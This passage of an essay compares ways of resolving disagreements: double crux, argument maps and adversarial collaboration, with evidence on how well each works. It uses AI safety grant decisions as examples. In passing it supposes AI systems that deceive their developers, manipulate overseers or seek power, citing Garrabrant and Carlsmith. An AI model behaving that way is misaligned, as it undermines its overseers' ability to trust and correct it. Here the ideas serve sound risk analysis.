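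Sabien's chapter cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann as part of the background to double crux. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those current probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann also assumed that both people update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability.

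Suppose Ruth and Karim both start at even odds that a developer will delay its next model. Ruth then reads three independent reports, each of which doubles the odds, so she is at 8 to 1, or 89%. Karim reads two other independent reports, each of which halves the odds, so he is at 1 to 4, or 20%. They tell each other only their percentages. If each knows how the other reasons and that their reports don't overlap, each can work out how strong the other's evidence is. The combined odds are 8 × ¼, or 2 to 1, so both move to 67%.

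They have agreed without giving any reasons, and no single report was a crux for either of them. Ruth would still have been at 80% if one of her reports had turned out to be worthless, and Karim would have been at 33% without one of his. The theorem is about where two ideal reasoners end up, and it doesn't imply that their disagreement rests on any one belief.

Real people also fail to meet its conditions, because they start from different priors, make mistakes, and doubt each other's judgement. A commenter on Sabien's chapter pointed out that a double crux always exists in a trivial sense, because the original question is one. Ruth, for example, would change her mind about the course if she became convinced that it did harm. People can also make a crux by bundling most of their reasons into one big claim. Neither kind of crux is much use, because the pair need one that is simpler than the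 original question and easier to check.

### Lewis's objection

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued in 2017 that useful double cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ. He thinks careful people usually base a belief on many considerations of moderate weight. For example, he would still be fairly sceptical that God exists if someone convinced him that evil is no argument against God, and a believer who came to accept that argument might still believe for other reasons. Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, share no single crux even though only two beliefs are involved.

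Sometimes only one person has a crux. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. Lewis expected to change his view substantially if he lost, but he thought Shulman could lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

Lewis also proposed a test for whether what people call a crux really is one. If giving up C would make someone give up B, that person can't consistently think B more probable than C, because ¬C → ¬B is the same as B → C, which means that P(C) ≥ P(B). Suppose a man is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad and says his crux is that it would cause a recession, but he is only 60% sure of the recession. He gives a 40% chance to there being no recession, so he should give at least a 40% chance to the tax rise not being bad. Either his numbers are wrong or he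 has other reasons for thinking the tax rise would be bad. Lewis offered to bet, at 5 to 1, that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the technique would break this rule. A CFAR staff member replied that he wasn't sure he disagreed.

The rule is a quick check on a prediction, but it doesn't apply directly to decisions. Although the funder considering the deception-detection tool was only 70% sure of her crux, she could still be certain that funding the tool was the best choice given what she knew.

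Lewis's larger worry was that double crux could make people's beliefs worse. Two people looking for a crux may settle on a consideration that deserves only modest weight, agree about it, and become more confident in a conclusion that weighs the considerations badly. He preferred a method he had seen good philosophers use, in which each person offers their strongest considerations. They rank these by how much each would change their confidence and how open they are to changing their minds about it, then discuss them in that order, moving on when a topic stops being productive. If one person raises something important that the other has never heard of, they often do better to stop talking and read about it.

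### How often people share a crux

Tyre accepted much of this, including that people often fail to find a double crux, but thought they could make progress without one. If Karim has a crux that Ruth doesn't share, investigating it can still change his vote, and one changed vote may be enough for a joint decision.

Tyre also argued that a belief can have many supports and still depend on one thing. For example, textbooks and school experiments give a person many reasons to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of those reasons are irrelevant if the person is standing on the moon. People who seem to disagree about a lot of evidence may instead disagree about a background assumption that determines which evidence matters.

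*New post* points out that a crux can also be a conjunction of beliefs. Ana's two beliefs together are a crux for her. This works well with two beliefs, but with ten, as Lewis observed, a great many combinations of small and large shifts would change the verdict, and none is the obvious one to discuss.

Tyre has a more ambitious reply. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's views each depend on 50 considerations, most of which point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. This would be very unlikely if the considerations were independent, so some deeper belief is probably producing the differences, and that belief is the crux. The argument is persuasive for strong disagreements but weaker when both people are close to the dividing line, because a few small, unrelated differences can then put them on opposite sides. If Karnofsky is right that almost any AI safety project is about as likely to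 do harm as good, many disagreements about whether a project helps or harms could be like that. The deeper belief may also be too broad for any single observation to settle, such as how far to trust AI companies.

CFAR instructors told one writer that they had always found a double crux when they looked, although it sometimes took more than five hours, by which time people may have talked themselves into one. In the comments on Sabien's chapter, a sceptic described how an eager student and an admired teacher might invent a crux together and count it as a success. A commenter with experience at CFAR thought this plausible but had tried to allow for it, partly by noticing whether people's views shifted once the facts came in. This commenter guessed that a belief has a single crux perhaps a third of the time. If whether one person has a single crux is independent of whether the other does, both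 would have one in about one case in nine, and the two cruxes would still have to match. The sceptic suggested that double cruxes might therefore exist about 5% of the time, and the CFAR commenter agreed that this sounded about right.

That figure is damaging for the formal technique. In 2017, Sabien said the technique would be highly valuable if people could find a double crux in 40–70% of disagreements, and that a rate of 10–25% would be a reason to stop working on it. According to the same commenter, CFAR came to put more weight on "the spirit of double crux", which means looking for what would change your own mind, making claims more concrete, and assuming the other person has reasons.

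### When the reason is a feeling

People asked for their reasons tend to give arguments, but the real cause of a belief is often a feeling. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this point in a comment on Sabien's original essay, which used school uniforms as its example. The essay treated "uniforms make students feel better about themselves" as too vague, but Wentworth thought this claim was a good place to start. The person probably means "I would have felt better about myself at school if we'd had uniforms", and that feeling has causes they can describe. Both people may then tell convincing stories, so they should also ask whose experience is more common.

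Karim's distrust of company safety teams might come from a year he spent on one, watching managers turn every finding into a product feature. A list of arguments wouldn't reveal that, but once he says it, Ruth can ask how typical his team was, and the 22 graduates can help answer.

Tyre goes further and describes double crux as almost always a conversation between two people's intuitions. When someone can't explain an intuition, Tyre suggests trying it on many examples and varying the details until the answer changes. For example, would Karim support the course if a university ran it, or if graduates promised not to work for AI companies? A yes to either question would show what is bothering him.

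Some people won't consider the opposite of what they believe, even for the sake of argument. A commenter on *The Basic Double Crux pattern* imagined asking someone to suppose that vaccines cause autism, and the person replying only that vaccines don't. Another commenter suggested that readers who think this happens only to unreasonable people should try the exercise on the question of advanced AI and extinction. Tyre agreed that supposing the opposite gets harder as people become upset. It is also harder in public, where saying "that would change my mind" can sound like an endorsement.

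### The evidence that it works

Most of the evidence comes from people who teach the technique. Tyre has seen it resolve disagreements completely, though mostly between CFAR staff, who know it very well. In one case, two people discussing open borders found that one of them expected almost no increase in immigration. They settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation. Sabien reported in 2017 that CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops, and that more of them found it useful than struggled with it.

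Lewis gave such reports very little weight, noting that chiropractors also have many satisfied customers. The teachers had invented the technique and had an interest in its success. The students had often paid a good deal to attend, and had enjoyed the company.

CFAR had pairs of workshop participants try the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help, and then fill in a short questionnaire. Of 124 people, 49% said they had found a double crux, far more than the later guess of 5%. Participants chose topics for the exercise, which probably made it easier, but many may also have reported a crux that wouldn't have survived a careful check. On average, people rated the value of the conversation 7.8 out of 10. Those who said they had found a double crux rated it 8.1, and those who hadn't rated it 7.6. This small difference supports the view that the general approach matters more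 than the double crux itself. These figures don't measure whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate.

CFAR also ran an informal comparison at one workshop. Tyre and a colleague taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien discussed with the other half how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. Sabien reported that the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterward. But only that group had been told to turn disagreements into specific predictions, and that advice alone could explain the difference. Tyre attributes about 60% of the technique's power to being specific.

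There appears to be no published controlled trial of double crux. Sabien's chapter says the technique has "yet to receive formal study". *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques* proposes a procedure for comparing such techniques, including double crux, but it isn't clear whether anyone carried it out.

Published examples are scarce too. Two users of LessWrong wrote up a double crux on whether the site's front page should feature a Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking. A reader asked for a simpler write-up, with a table of each person's answer before and after. Lewis thought most of what the two called cruxes were just considerations they found important.

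The most relevant transcript for AI safety is a 2021 conversation between Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, facilitated by Tyre. They disagreed about whether researchers should put more effort into AI systems that know very little about people, such as systems that work only on physics. Garrabrant argued that once a system has to model people, its overseers will find it very hard to tell whether it is trying to manipulate them. Shah was more optimistic about oversight and thought systems without models of people were much less likely to succeed.

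Garrabrant changed Shah's mind about one supporting point. Shah had argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, but Garrabrant persuaded him that the training method can matter a lot too, because people reveal much more about themselves when they judge a system's reasoning as well as its results. The two then traced much of their disagreement to how well people will be able to check what an AI system is thinking, a question neither could settle by looking it up. When Tyre asked Shah whether his optimism was a crux, Shah said it would depend on why he lost it, since many connected beliefs lay behind it. His answer is much closer to Lewis's picture of a considered belief than to Sabien's. By the end, Shah was slightly more interested in Garrabrant's proposal but still wouldn't have put resources into it, and Garrabrant said the conversation hadn't changed his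 own views much.

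## Argument maps: drawing the premises behind a verdict

Shah's optimism rested on many connected beliefs, too many for two people to keep track of easily in conversation. An argument map is a diagram that shows which of these claims support or oppose which others. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, traces the idea to the nineteenth century, but it became popular only recently, partly because software made drawing and redrawing the boxes less tedious.

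Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, describe the argument-mapping conventions they taught to first-year students at Princeton. The conclusion goes at the top. Below it, each reason has a green bracket labelled "because" and each objection a red one labelled "however". Claims that support the conclusion only together share a bracket, while claims that support it independently have separate ones. A dashed border marks a premise the argument needs but the text never states.

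Beginners find it hard to tell joint premises from separate reasons. Twardy (2004), in *Argument maps improve critical thinking*, often saw this mistake in students' maps. In a dispute about a project, someone who draws three joint premises as three separate reasons will wrongly think that if one were false, the other two would still support the conclusion.

### A map for one grant

The funder considering the deception-detection tool might draw this map. Her conclusion is that the grant would reduce the risk from AI.

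- Because:
  - A1. The tool catches most models that deceive their developer.
  - A2. The developer will hold back a model that fails the test.
  - A3 (unstated). The developer will run the test before each release.
- Because:
  - B1. The team will publish the deceptive models it builds to try out the tool.
  - B2 (unstated). Other safety researchers will learn something from them.
- However:
  - C1. Some dangerous models will pass.
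  - C2. The developer will release a model that passes, when it would otherwise have held it back.
  - A3 again.

To find an unstated premise, she assumes the stated ones are true and asks how the reason could still fail. The tool might work, and the developer might be willing to act on a bad result, but neither would help if nobody ran the test. That gives her A3.

She then crosses out one premise at a time. Removing any A premise removes the whole first reason. Whether that reverses her verdict depends on how strong the remaining reasons are, so she also needs to give each reason a rough weight. Suppose the first reason is worth +5, the second +1 and the objection −4, for a total of +2.

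| Premise struck out | What goes with it | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | First reason | −3 |
| A3 | First reason and the objection | +1 |
| B1 or B2 | Second reason | +1 |
| C1 or C2 | The objection | +6 |

Only A1 and A2 reverse the verdict. If A3 is false, nobody runs the test, so the first reason fails, but the test can't give anyone false reassurance either. A simple list of cruxes wouldn't show that both sides of the argument need A3, so she could easily have thought it mattered as much as the other two.

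A second funder could accept every premise on this map and still oppose the grant. If he thought the first reason was worth only +2, his total would be −1. The two funders' maps would be identical, so neither could find the disagreement by looking at them. Some software lets people thicken the line from a stronger reason, which helps a little, but they still have to discuss how much each reason is worth.

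### Putting probabilities on the premises

Striking out a premise treats it as certainly false, but people seldom learn that a premise is certainly false. It is more realistic to give each premise a probability. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 90% chance that the developer will run the test, a 70% chance that the tool then catches most deceptive models, and an 80% chance that the developer then holds back the ones that fail. The first reason then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.5. If the second reason has a probability of 0.4 and the objection 0.27 (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5), the expected value of the grant is about +1.8.

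She can now use the break-even calculation on any premise. If everything else stays the same, the grant is worth making as long as her probability for A2, currently 80%, doesn't fall below about 22%. Her verdict is therefore much less fragile than it appeared from the striking-out test.

However, some premises are connected. A tool that misses most deceptive models will also pass more of the dangerous ones, so if A1 is false, C1 is almost certainly true. If she strikes out A1 and leaves C1 at 60%, the expected value is −0.7. If she also raises C1 to 100%, it falls to −1.4.

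Multiplying the probabilities of premises is especially misleading when several of them depend on the same underlying fact. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless. A careful developer has a 90% chance of doing each thing an argument requires, and a careless one has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each premise has a probability of 50%. Multiplying two of them gives 25%, but the probability that both are true is 41%. With five premises, multiplying gives about 3%, but the right answer is about 30%.

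The remedy is to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. A developer that has done the first thing is probably a careful one, so the second premise should get 82%, and the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. This is simple with two kinds of developer and invented numbers, but much harder in a real dispute, where people have to imagine that four uncertain things have already happened and then judge a fifth.

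### The 2019 map of alignment hypotheses

Two years before his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah helped map part of the debate about AI alignment. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) is a diagram with notes on 15 disputed questions. Arrows lead from the answers to the risks and research approaches they make more or less plausible. Cottier and Shah stressed that the arrows stood for evidence and loose connections, not strict logic, and that readers might disagree with them.

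One question is whether today's machine-learning methods will scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. If they will, safety research on current systems is more likely to apply to the dangerous ones. Otherwise, the case for theoretical work on the nature of intelligence is stronger. Another is whether AI will improve in a sudden jump, which would leave less opportunity to correct mistakes.

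These questions affect how useful a research programme would be, but the map has much less on whether the programme might do harm. A reader pointed out that it omitted how cautious AI developers would be by default, and Cottier agreed that this seemed like a crux. It also omitted misuse of AI and, apart from the question of sudden jumps, how soon AGI might arrive. In the funder's small map, A2, A3 and C2 are all about what a developer would do, so the 2019 map would have been little help with her decision.

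Adding more to the diagram would have made it harder to read. When a reader suggested another arrow, Cottier replied that the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the "clutter budget". In 2021, another reader, who had started using the map to analyse technology companies, thought several arrows were missing. This reader began rebuilding the map in software that could handle probabilities, then stopped to ask whether the map still mattered to anyone's "live models or active plans".

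Cottier had already written that he and Shah were trying to lay out part of the debate as a starting point for others. He thought the map could also help people decide what to work on, although they hadn't designed it for that.

### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

Cottier and a larger team then tried to turn the map into a quantitative model. They built it in Analytica, a program in which each box can hold a probability or a calculation. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the result, which draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The model begins with general assumptions about intelligence and analogies such as human evolution, continues through the ways advanced AI might develop, and ends with the ways people might lose control of it.

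The team dealt with the clutter by nesting diagrams. Most boxes in the top diagram open into diagrams of their own, so a reader can follow one part at a time. Nesting also makes it harder to notice when an assumption in one part affects another.

One branch of the model, for example, covered research on iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a proposal for training AI systems in steps, with people using the current system to help them supervise its more capable successor. The branch held only if three premises were all true: the research would be ready before advanced AI arrived, the resulting systems could compete with less safe ones, and a system could fully satisfy the training objective only by trying to do what its overseers wanted.

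The team said the part on safety research was much less finished than the rest, partly because researchers often hadn't explained how their work would reduce risk. The team was also unsure how to treat research that fell short of its goal but produced useful insights. The IDA branch covered only whether the research would succeed, so it left out the possibility that the work would do harm, for example by speeding up AI progress.

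*Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence*, one of the team's progress reports, says that the model's main outputs were the probabilities of different disasters, which were meant to guide decisions. To get those probabilities, the team would have to ask experts for estimates. *Elicitation for modeling transformative AI risks* explains that experts disagreed about what some of the terms meant, so an average of their answers might combine replies to different questions. The team therefore began by having people sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices. It had tried this on its own members but not yet on outside experts, and it wondered whether the map itself might be more valuable than any numbers.

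There appears to be no published case of anyone using either map to choose between projects. The reader who applied the 2019 map to technology companies came closest.

In 2023, members of the MTAIR team built a smaller model of a single argument, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case that AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe. The argument has six premises, including that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power than superficially useful ones that do. Carlsmith's estimates for the premises multiplied to about 5%, and the median among the experts who reviewed his report was about 9%. A few reviewers left gaps in their estimates because they were reluctant to accept how he had divided up the question, and averaging the others' numbers leaves out that kind of disagreement.

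Which outcome is broken into steps also affects the estimate. Carlsmith listed things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, while Nate Soares of MIRI listed things that must all go right to prevent one. Someone with complete and consistent beliefs would reach the same probability either way, but every list leaves things out. Carlsmith's approach can understate the risk by missing other routes to disaster, while Soares's can miss ways people might avoid catastrophe even if some things go wrong.

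A single premise can also hide a good deal of disagreement. Participants in a workshop on the 2023 model noticed that the premise about alignment being hard was compatible with several very different futures. Well-behaved AI systems would be available to help with defence in some of these futures but not in others. To estimate the next premise, participants had to consider all of them and weight them by likelihood.

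*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), the most recent work to build on MTAIR, used language models to turn written arguments into probability models within minutes instead of weeks. Meyer describes the extraction as imperfect and the validation as preliminary.

People who want to examine one project may not need anything so elaborate. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) provides a worksheet where researchers state which dangers their own work addresses, whether the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, and whether the approach greatly reduces general capabilities or economic usefulness. Filling it in brings out unstated premises, as the funder's search for A3 did. But the worksheet is a list, so it won't show which premises support the verdict only in combination.

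### What studies of mapping have measured

Suppose the funder shows her map to a colleague who opposes the grant. He may get better at analysing arguments, come to understand why she supports the grant, or change his vote. Any of these can happen without the others. Almost all the research on argument mapping is about skill at analysing arguments, and most of it comes from university courses.

Álvarez Ortiz (2007), in *Does Philosophy Improve Critical Thinking Skills?*, pooled studies that gave undergraduates multiple-choice reasoning tests before and after a course. Philosophy students improved, but apparently less than students in critical thinking courses. They improved much less than students whose courses included a lot of practice in argument mapping.

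Van Gelder, who supervised that thesis, later pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses based on mapping. The average effect size (the gain divided by the spread of scores) was about 0.7, and it was 0.85 in the 15 studies where students did the most mapping. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Van Gelder compares these results with an effect of about 0.11 for a semester at university and 0.34 for college teaching of critical thinking in general.

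These comparisons are between different students at different universities, and as of 2015 nobody had randomly assigned students to a mapping course or a similar course without maps. Van Gelder had also helped to develop mapping software. The choice of test seems to matter a great deal. His group used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues criticise as unreliable. They cite research in which students took both that test and the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the effect on the LSAT section was only a third as large. If that held for all 26 studies, the average would fall from 0.7 to a little over 0.2.

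Cullen and colleagues therefore used the LSAT and added a control group. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from professional philosophy. They spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and received detailed feedback. The 56 control students were also Princeton freshmen, and the researchers tried to recruit people who had wanted a place in the seminar but hadn't got one. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the control students about 0.5 more. The effect size was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The control students had started slightly ahead, and people with higher first scores tended to improve less. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the seminar's advantage was 1.5 questions.

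They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 from a philosophy lecture course, on the same topics and readings. A grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored the seminar students higher, with an effect size of 0.87, though with so few essays the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.48.

This is the best evidence for mapping, but the study tested a whole seminar rather than diagrams alone. The control students had no comparable training in argument analysis, so the close reading and weekly feedback might have produced much of the gain without any diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and had begun laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with matching prose explanations.

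The essay grader scored how well students understood the arguments they had read, and seminar students did better on that too. But explaining a philosopher's argument is easier than understanding a colleague who keeps objecting to a grant, because the philosopher has already written the argument down. The researchers didn't measure opinions, although they could have asked whether mapping one of the seminar's texts, Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, changed anyone's mind.

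*Argumentative Reasoning* (Ricco, 2025), a newer review, has the same emphasis. It covers research on reasoning in arguments more broadly and links skill in such reasoning to better learning and writing.

For the other two outcomes, researchers have to look beyond maps. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people argued about political issues with an AI partner. Some defended their own view while the AI argued against it, and others played devil's advocate. Immediately afterwards, opinions were slightly less polarised among those who defended their own view than among the devil's advocates (an effect size of 0.20). The devil's advocates also understood the other side's perspective less well at first (0.53), but the benefits of playing that role appeared later. A questionnaire at the end of a mapping session could therefore miss a slow change of mind or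 record one that doesn't last.

A map also sets out reasons and objections side by side, and the effect of this on people's opinions is unclear. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) notes that earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether balanced arguments make people more moderate or more extreme. It draws on a survey experiment in which 1,078 people gave their opinions on six ways of generating electricity and rated how persuasive various arguments were. People who read the same arguments can disagree about which are persuasive, just as the two funders disagreed about how much weight to give the first reason.

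## Adversarial collaboration: opponents design a test together

Two people who weigh the same reasons differently can stop arguing and look for data that would change at least one of their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a study together, agree beforehand what each result would mean, and publish the findings jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped name the method in 2001, but he wasn't the first to use it. After Edwin Locke told them about a similar collaboration he had mediated in the 1980s, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) apologised in *Erratum* for having called the method new.

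### How Latham and Erez found the source of their dispute

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez studied whether people work harder towards a goal if they help to set it. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's suggested that it makes little difference. SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a retrospective from an association of workplace psychologists, describes how they went through each other's studies with Locke in the room, looking for differences in procedure that might explain the conflict. Latham's tasks seemed more important than Erez's. Her participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, while each of his met alone with a supervisor or experimenter. She worked in Israel, which is more collectivist than the United States and Canada, where he ran his studies. They also compared the words they used to assign a goal. Latham thanked people for taking part and told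 them that the goal was difficult but attainable. Erez told them what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

They then designed four experiments to find out which differences mattered. Latham, Erez and Locke reported in 1988 that the main one was the wording of the instructions. People who were given a goal with some explanation and encouragement did as well as people who had helped to set one, so participation seemed to have a large effect mainly when Erez compared it with a curt instruction. Several smaller differences contributed, including whether participants had chosen their own goal before the experimenter gave them another. Task importance, group discussion and culture had little or no effect.

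They came up with the list of possible explanations by talking, and it included some that neither had considered before. But they couldn't find out which one was right by talking alone. If they had stopped there, each could have kept preferring whichever explanation suited their own theory.

### From a disagreement to a joint paper

Kahneman learned from experience that agreeing on a test isn't enough to settle a disagreement. In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls disagreeing with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The experiment would produce that result, but within minutes she would explain why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his theory, he did the same. Once people know a result, they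 can work backwards to a slightly amended theory that allows it, which is much easier than thinking of the amendment in advance. Kahneman called this advantage the "15 IQ point benefit".

Ruth and Karim, who are deciding whether to fund a training course, have the same problem on a smaller scale. Their decision now depends on whether 22 graduates on company safety teams mostly test models for danger or mostly make products more useful. If they wrote to ask and 14 said they test for danger, Karim might reply that people naturally describe their jobs that way. Ruth might raise a similar objection if the answer went against her.

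So they begin by agreeing what to count. Each graduate will list last month's tasks and the hours they took. A task is danger testing if it produced a report on harmful behaviour, and product work if it produced a change that customers would notice. Some tasks do both, such as stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice, and the opponents have to decide how to classify these before they see how many there are.

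Next, both write down their predictions and what each result would mean. Ruth expects two-thirds of the graduates to spend most of their time on danger testing, while Karim expects a quarter. Karim will vote for the course if the share is more than half, and Ruth will vote against it if the share is less than half. They agree that fewer than 15 replies will count as no result.

They also choose an arbiter they both trust. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, records what each has promised, and controls the data. Under the protocol that Kahneman and his co-authors published in 2001, the arbiter can publish with only one of the opponents if the other refuses to cooperate. Researchers now usually preregister the study too, which means posting the plan publicly before they collect data. Ruth and Karim can then send the letters, sort the replies and write up the result together, each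 adding a separate comment if they still disagree.

Under the 2001 protocol, both sides also agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another. People will think of new objections when they see a result they dislike, and a second experiment can test those objections.

In double crux, Ruth and Karim agreed on what would follow if most of the 22 tested for danger. In an adversarial collaboration, they also agree on how to find out whether most did, before either knows the answer. Preregistration alone doesn't achieve this. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) points out that like-minded researchers can preregister a study without any of them proposing a different measure or trying to prove the hypothesis wrong.

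Agreeing on a measure can be hard. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested whether conservatives, or extremists on both sides, hold their beliefs more rigidly than other people. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used. The only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs when they see evidence. A moderator who had taken no side in the debate analysed the data from 6,181 Americans. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small to notice in daily life.

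The opponents in that study deliberately left open how large an effect would have to be to matter, planning to decide together once they had seen all the evidence. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, by contrast, one side preregistered 20% as the level at which student support for restrictions would be a problem, while admitting that any such figure is somewhat arbitrary. Funders also need to set a threshold in advance, because otherwise they can agree on the result and still disagree about the grant. The break-even calculation gives each of them a threshold that isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the benefits and harms they have already written down.

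### How often the opponents change their minds

Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth both turned out to be partly right in a dispute over money and happiness. Kahneman had reported in 2010 that happiness stops rising with income somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, but in 2021 Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. The two re-examined the question together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. American Scientist attributes the original conflict to standard statistical practices and assumptions that they had used.

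Most of what is known about how participants in general see the method comes from a survey. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects and heard from 29, who had worked on 13 projects. Three had been arbiters. Asked whether either side had shifted its beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and about 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. One person in that last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition holds, and another said that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

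The question behind the 34% figure was about "either of you", and some people answered that their opponent had moved towards them, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of the participants changed their own minds. Five thought their opponent should have moved further. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view.

Perhaps the results really were balanced. One arbiter, who had worked on several collaborations, had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified it because both sides had usually been exaggerating. People whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer the survey, or may not have recognised that they had lost. Kahneman would have expected some people not to recognise it. All three of his own experimental collaborations produced messy results in which both sides had made wrong predictions, and he decided that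 this was a good outcome. Researchers tend to choose experiments that suit their own theories, and an opponent pushes for the ones that don't.

The participants were more positive about the experience. Most found it harder than their usual projects, largely because they had to negotiate every choice of method. But most thought the research was better, and none thought it was worse. Serious conflict was rare. Of the 29 participants, 27 would do it again, though nine of these would want the right question or a carefully chosen opponent. One would not, and another had retired and didn't answer.

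However, all 29 came from projects that had been published or were close to publication. Isch and colleagues identified one project whose members had given up on a joint paper, but nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to finish it replied. The replies therefore leave out the people most likely to say "never again", such as those who quit after months of quarrelling about methods.

Ten of the 29 people who replied reported a shift in beliefs, but another 58 didn't reply. Even among the projects that Isch and colleagues found, the true share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of those 58 would have reported a shift, to 78%, if all of them would have. The answers also depend on memory, because nobody measured beliefs before and after the projects. Tetlock and Clark had themselves worked on one of the 18 projects, the study of political rigidity.

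### A dispute about faces and a dispute about consciousness

A more recent collaboration, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026), did record how confident the two sides were. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a set of pictures. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

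The researchers used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims, which helped identify the central disagreements. The models also drafted experimental designs, which people refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities. The overestimation was indeed greater when the two matched. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

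This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. The camps might have converged just as much if they had read the same results in somebody else's paper, or if they had designed the study without AI. Mellers and colleagues say they didn't test their method against ordinary adversarial collaboration or any other way of resolving disputes. A fair comparison would need to assign many disputes at random to the different methods.

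An earlier, much larger project had a less clear-cut result. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself, and its supporters expect that network to be mainly towards the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and gives a central role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

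Leading supporters of both theories helped write the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. Researchers with no commitment to either theory ran the experiments, in which 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity in three ways, including with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
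|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image | Passed, although few electrodes showed it |
| Integrated information | Visual areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised while the image is visible | Not found; the synchrony was brief |
| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity carries the content of what people see | Mixed; it distinguished faces from objects, but mostly not which way a face was turned |
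| Global workspace | Prefrontal activity surges when the image appears and again when it disappears | Found when it appeared, but not when it disappeared |

The theorists interpreted this very differently. The supporters of integrated information theory said the results corroborated their overall claim. They thought sparse coverage quite possibly explained the missing synchrony, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the analysts had departed from the preregistered rule for choosing electrodes. A reply in defence of the workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, argues that the study confirmed several key predictions. It adds that the study couldn't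 test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because people saw every image clearly.

Theorists may think of these objections only after a disappointing result, but the objections may still be correct. A prediction depends on the theory and on assumptions, such as where the electrodes are. Suppose a theorist is 80% sure of her theory. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the experiment will miss the pattern she predicts if the theory is true, and an 80% chance that the pattern won't appear if it is false. When the pattern doesn't appear, her confidence should fall only to 67%. If she had put the chance of a miss at 5%, it should fall to 20%. A small change of mind can therefore be reasonable, provided she chose the 40% before she saw the result.

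Ferrante and colleagues had preregistered which predictions mattered most, but they concluded that their field urgently needs a quantitative way to combine results like these. They declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. After the team announced its first results in 2023, many experts signed an open letter saying that integrated information theory wasn't scientific. The philosopher Tim Bayne recalls in ScienceAlert that Kahneman had advised the team early on not to expect anyone to change their mind, even if the results clearly favoured one theory.

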